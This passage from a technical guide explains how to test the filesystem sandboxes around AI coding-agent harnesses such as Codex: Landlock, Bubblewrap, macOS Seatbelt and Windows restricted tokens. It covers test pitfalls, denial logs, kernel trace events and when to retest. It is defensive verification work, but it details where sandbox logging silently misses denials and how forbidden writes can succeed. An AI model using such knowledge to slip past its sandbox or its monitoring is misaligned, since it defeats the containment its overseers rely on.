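**Root and administrator accounts.** A test that runs as root doesn't show what would happen under Ana's account, because root can bypass most ordinary file permissions. Root can also enforce a Landlock ruleset without setting `no_new_privs`, so sandboxed commands may still start setuid programs that gain rights. On Windows, files that an elevated program creates normally belong to the Administrators group, which affects tests of whether an owner can change an ACL. The observer may need administrator rights to read logs, but the test program should run under an ordinary account.

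**Containers.** A container uses the host's kernel, so a test in a container with an older Linux distribution doesn't test an older kernel. The Landlock ABI query returns the version the host's kernel supports, unless the container's system-call filter blocks the query. The container may also block user namespaces, which Bubblewrap needs. Testing different kernels requires virtual machines or separate computers.

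The developer can also use a virtual machine to test a kernel with Landlock disabled. Salaün explains that the `lsm=` boot parameter determines which security modules the kernel starts. If the developer leaves `landlock` out of this parameter and restarts the machine, the query should return EOPNOTSUPP, and a harness that needs Landlock should refuse to run commands.

When an agent runs the test suite, the agent's own sandbox can block writes in the control test, which runs without the sandbox under test, and make it fail. On Linux, the denial log gives the ID of the Landlock domain that blocked the write, so the developer can check whether it was the sandbox under test or one around it.

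On OverlayFS, the test program must write through the same directory tree that the harness's Landlock rule covers, either the merged directory or the upper layer. Otherwise, Landlock blocks even the writes that the rule is meant to allow.

WSL2 runs a real Linux kernel, and Codex uses its Linux sandbox there, so the results belong with the Linux results and provide no evidence about Codex's native Windows sandbox. Windows drives normally appear under paths such as `/mnt/c` through a different filesystem, so a workspace there needs a separate run. OpenAI supported WSL1 only up to Codex 0.114, so later versions should produce a refusal on WSL1.

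**Letter case.** Whether `.git` and `.GIT` are the same directory can depend on the disk or the parent directory as well as the operating system. A Mac can have a case-sensitive disk, and Linux and Windows can set case sensitivity for individual directories. Before the tests start, the observer should create a file called `canary` in the disposable workspace and look for it as `CANARY`. If it finds the file, writing to `shop/.GIT/config` must fail. Otherwise, `.GIT` is an ordinary directory in `shop`, and the policy allows the write.

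### What existing test suites check

The Linux kernel includes a Landlock test suite, which tests the mechanism rather than any product's policy. The suite has several of the controls that Ana's tests need. OpenBMC's *fs test*, a copy of the suite's filesystem tests, includes a case with no restriction and a helper that returns the exact error of a failed attempt, so the tests can distinguish EACCES from EXDEV. In Google's *fs test*, another copy, the tests create their own four-megabyte temporary filesystem, so a faulty test is less likely to damage other files.

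The suite also covers cases that a short list of operations would miss. Salaün (2021) added tests of bind mounts and OverlayFS. Openwall (2021) describes changes that include swapping two files in a single step and removing a directory through two different system calls. In *Commit 26642864*, Torvalds merged later additions into the kernel that test special filesystems and check whether the running kernel supports a filesystem before using it.

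Landlock's main filesystem test file had 4,877 lines in version 6.9-rc4 of the Linux kernel (Salaün, *Landlock tests*). When the suite runs, it prints the number of test cases, each of which may contain dozens of checks. A developer should record that number for the kernel under test.

For Codex, the clearest published count is still the early Windows sandbox's 37 passes in 41 tests. Developers can also run their own test program in Codex's sandbox:

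```
codex sandbox macos --log-denials ./probe overwrite /Users/ana/Documents/canary.txt
codex sandbox linux ./probe overwrite /home/ana/Documents/canary.txt
codex sandbox windows probe.exe overwrite C:\Users\ana\Documents\canary.txt
```

These commands follow OpenAI's documentation from spring 2026. `codex sandbox landlock` is an alias for the Linux command, but Codex uses Bubblewrap by default, so the name doesn't show which mechanism is active. Because the commands start the sandbox directly, they don't test whether Codex applies it to an ordinary tool call. At least one test should check this by running the whole harness with a fixed reply in place of the model's.

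Microsoft divides MXC's tests into unit, integration and end-to-end tests. The end-to-end tests are in their own package and run with `cargo test -p wxc_e2e_tests`. The June README lists the test commands but not the number of cases. Because that version could generate overly permissive policies, passing its tests would not show that Ana's policy holds, so she still needs her own cases for `Documents` and `shop\.git`.

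### Finding out why a write failed

Denial logs help when a permitted write fails or when the developer doesn't know what blocked a forbidden one. They can't replace the canary files, because the sandbox logs no denial when a forbidden write succeeds.

On Linux, the kernel's audit system can record Landlock denials from ABI 7 onwards. The relevant part of a record looks roughly like this:

```
domain=1a6fdc679 blockers=fs.write_file path="/home/ana/Documents/canary.txt"
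```

The `blockers` field in the Landlock record lists the missing rights. The accompanying system-call record contains `exit=-13`, the number for EACCES. An ordinary permission error has the same number, so you need the Landlock record to tell which mechanism refused the write.

By default, however, the audit log leaves out denials that occur after the sandboxed process has started another program. An agent harness restricts a child process and then starts a shell, so the tests need a record of these denials. The harness should set the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` to log them. Salaün also warns that the audit system may drop records when its queue is full, so a missing record doesn't prove that Landlock allowed the write.

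Linux 7.3 adds tracepoints, which are places in the kernel where a developer can turn on detailed event reports. *History log of /linux/include/trace/events/landlock.h* dates their merge to 21 August 2026. The trace events appear whatever the audit settings are, and several help when a forbidden write succeeds:

| Event | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `landlock_create_ruleset` | the rights the ruleset handles, and so any that a library has dropped |
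| `landlock_add_rule_fs` | the path and rights of each rule |
| `landlock_enforce_domain` | whether the restriction took effect, and on which threads |
| `landlock_deny_access_fs` | the refused path, the missing rights and the domain that blocked the write |
| `landlock_free_domain` | the total number of denials, including those the audit log left out |

If a command changes `Documents`, the developer can first check that `landlock_enforce_domain` appeared. The values `complete=1` and `process_wide=1` together mean that the domain covers the whole process (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock Trace Events*). If both are present, the developer can then check whether `landlock_add_rule_fs` shows a rule on too broad a directory, such as Ana's home directory. Reading these events requires administrator rights and reveals file paths from every Landlock sandbox on the machine.

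On macOS, this command shows recent messages from the sandbox:

```
log show --last 2m --predicate 'sender == "Sandbox"'
```

A Seatbelt denial message usually includes the program's name, an operation such as `file-write-data` and the path. Profiles can turn logging off for individual rules, so a missing message doesn't prove that Seatbelt allowed the operation. Codex's `--log-denials` option collects the denials for one command.

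Seatbelt can cause failures that don't look like refused writes. Trail of Bits reports that a program may abort with exit code 134 after a violation. If the profile blocks access to file metadata, an existing file can appear to be missing. A program that hangs may be waiting for a system service that the profile doesn't allow it to contact. These problems mostly occur with profiles that deny by default.

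On Windows, Microsoft's free Process Monitor tool can record each file operation with its path, requested rights and result. The result is "access denied" whether the ordinary check or the check on restricting SIDs failed. To find out which, the developer can repeat the write under the same account without the restricted token. If that write succeeds, the check on restricting SIDs caused the refusal. For Codex's elevated sandbox, the developer would repeat the write under the sandbox account, because a successful write under Ana's account wouldn't show what the sandbox account may do.

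MXC has a `--debug` option and can report events through Event Tracing for Windows. It also has a learning mode, which records the accesses a program needs. If this mode also allows those accesses, a forbidden write will succeed, so the developer must rerun the tests with the mode off before accepting a result.

### When to run the tests again

A passing result applies to one combination of software, policy and machine. These changes can make it out of date:

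| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| a new version of the harness, Bubblewrap or MXC | the smaller set on every affected system |
| a new version of macOS or Windows, or a new Linux release | the full matrix on that system |
| a small kernel or security update | the smaller set, plus cases for any filesystem it changes |
| new writable roots or protected paths | the cases at the new boundaries |
| a workspace on another disk or in a container | attribute, link and letter-case tests in the new place |
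| different boot parameters or container settings | detection first, then the smaller set |
| newly installed software on Windows | the scan for folders open to Everyone, and the shared-folder case |

Small updates belong in the table because they can change a filesystem without changing the Landlock ABI version. Phoronix's *OverlayFS Sees Many Fixes Thanks To AI Code Review* reports fixes for Linux 7.4 that developers also marked for existing stable kernels. Two of the fixes concern directories that ignore letter case. After such an update, a developer whose harness runs in containers should repeat the OverlayFS and letter-case tests.
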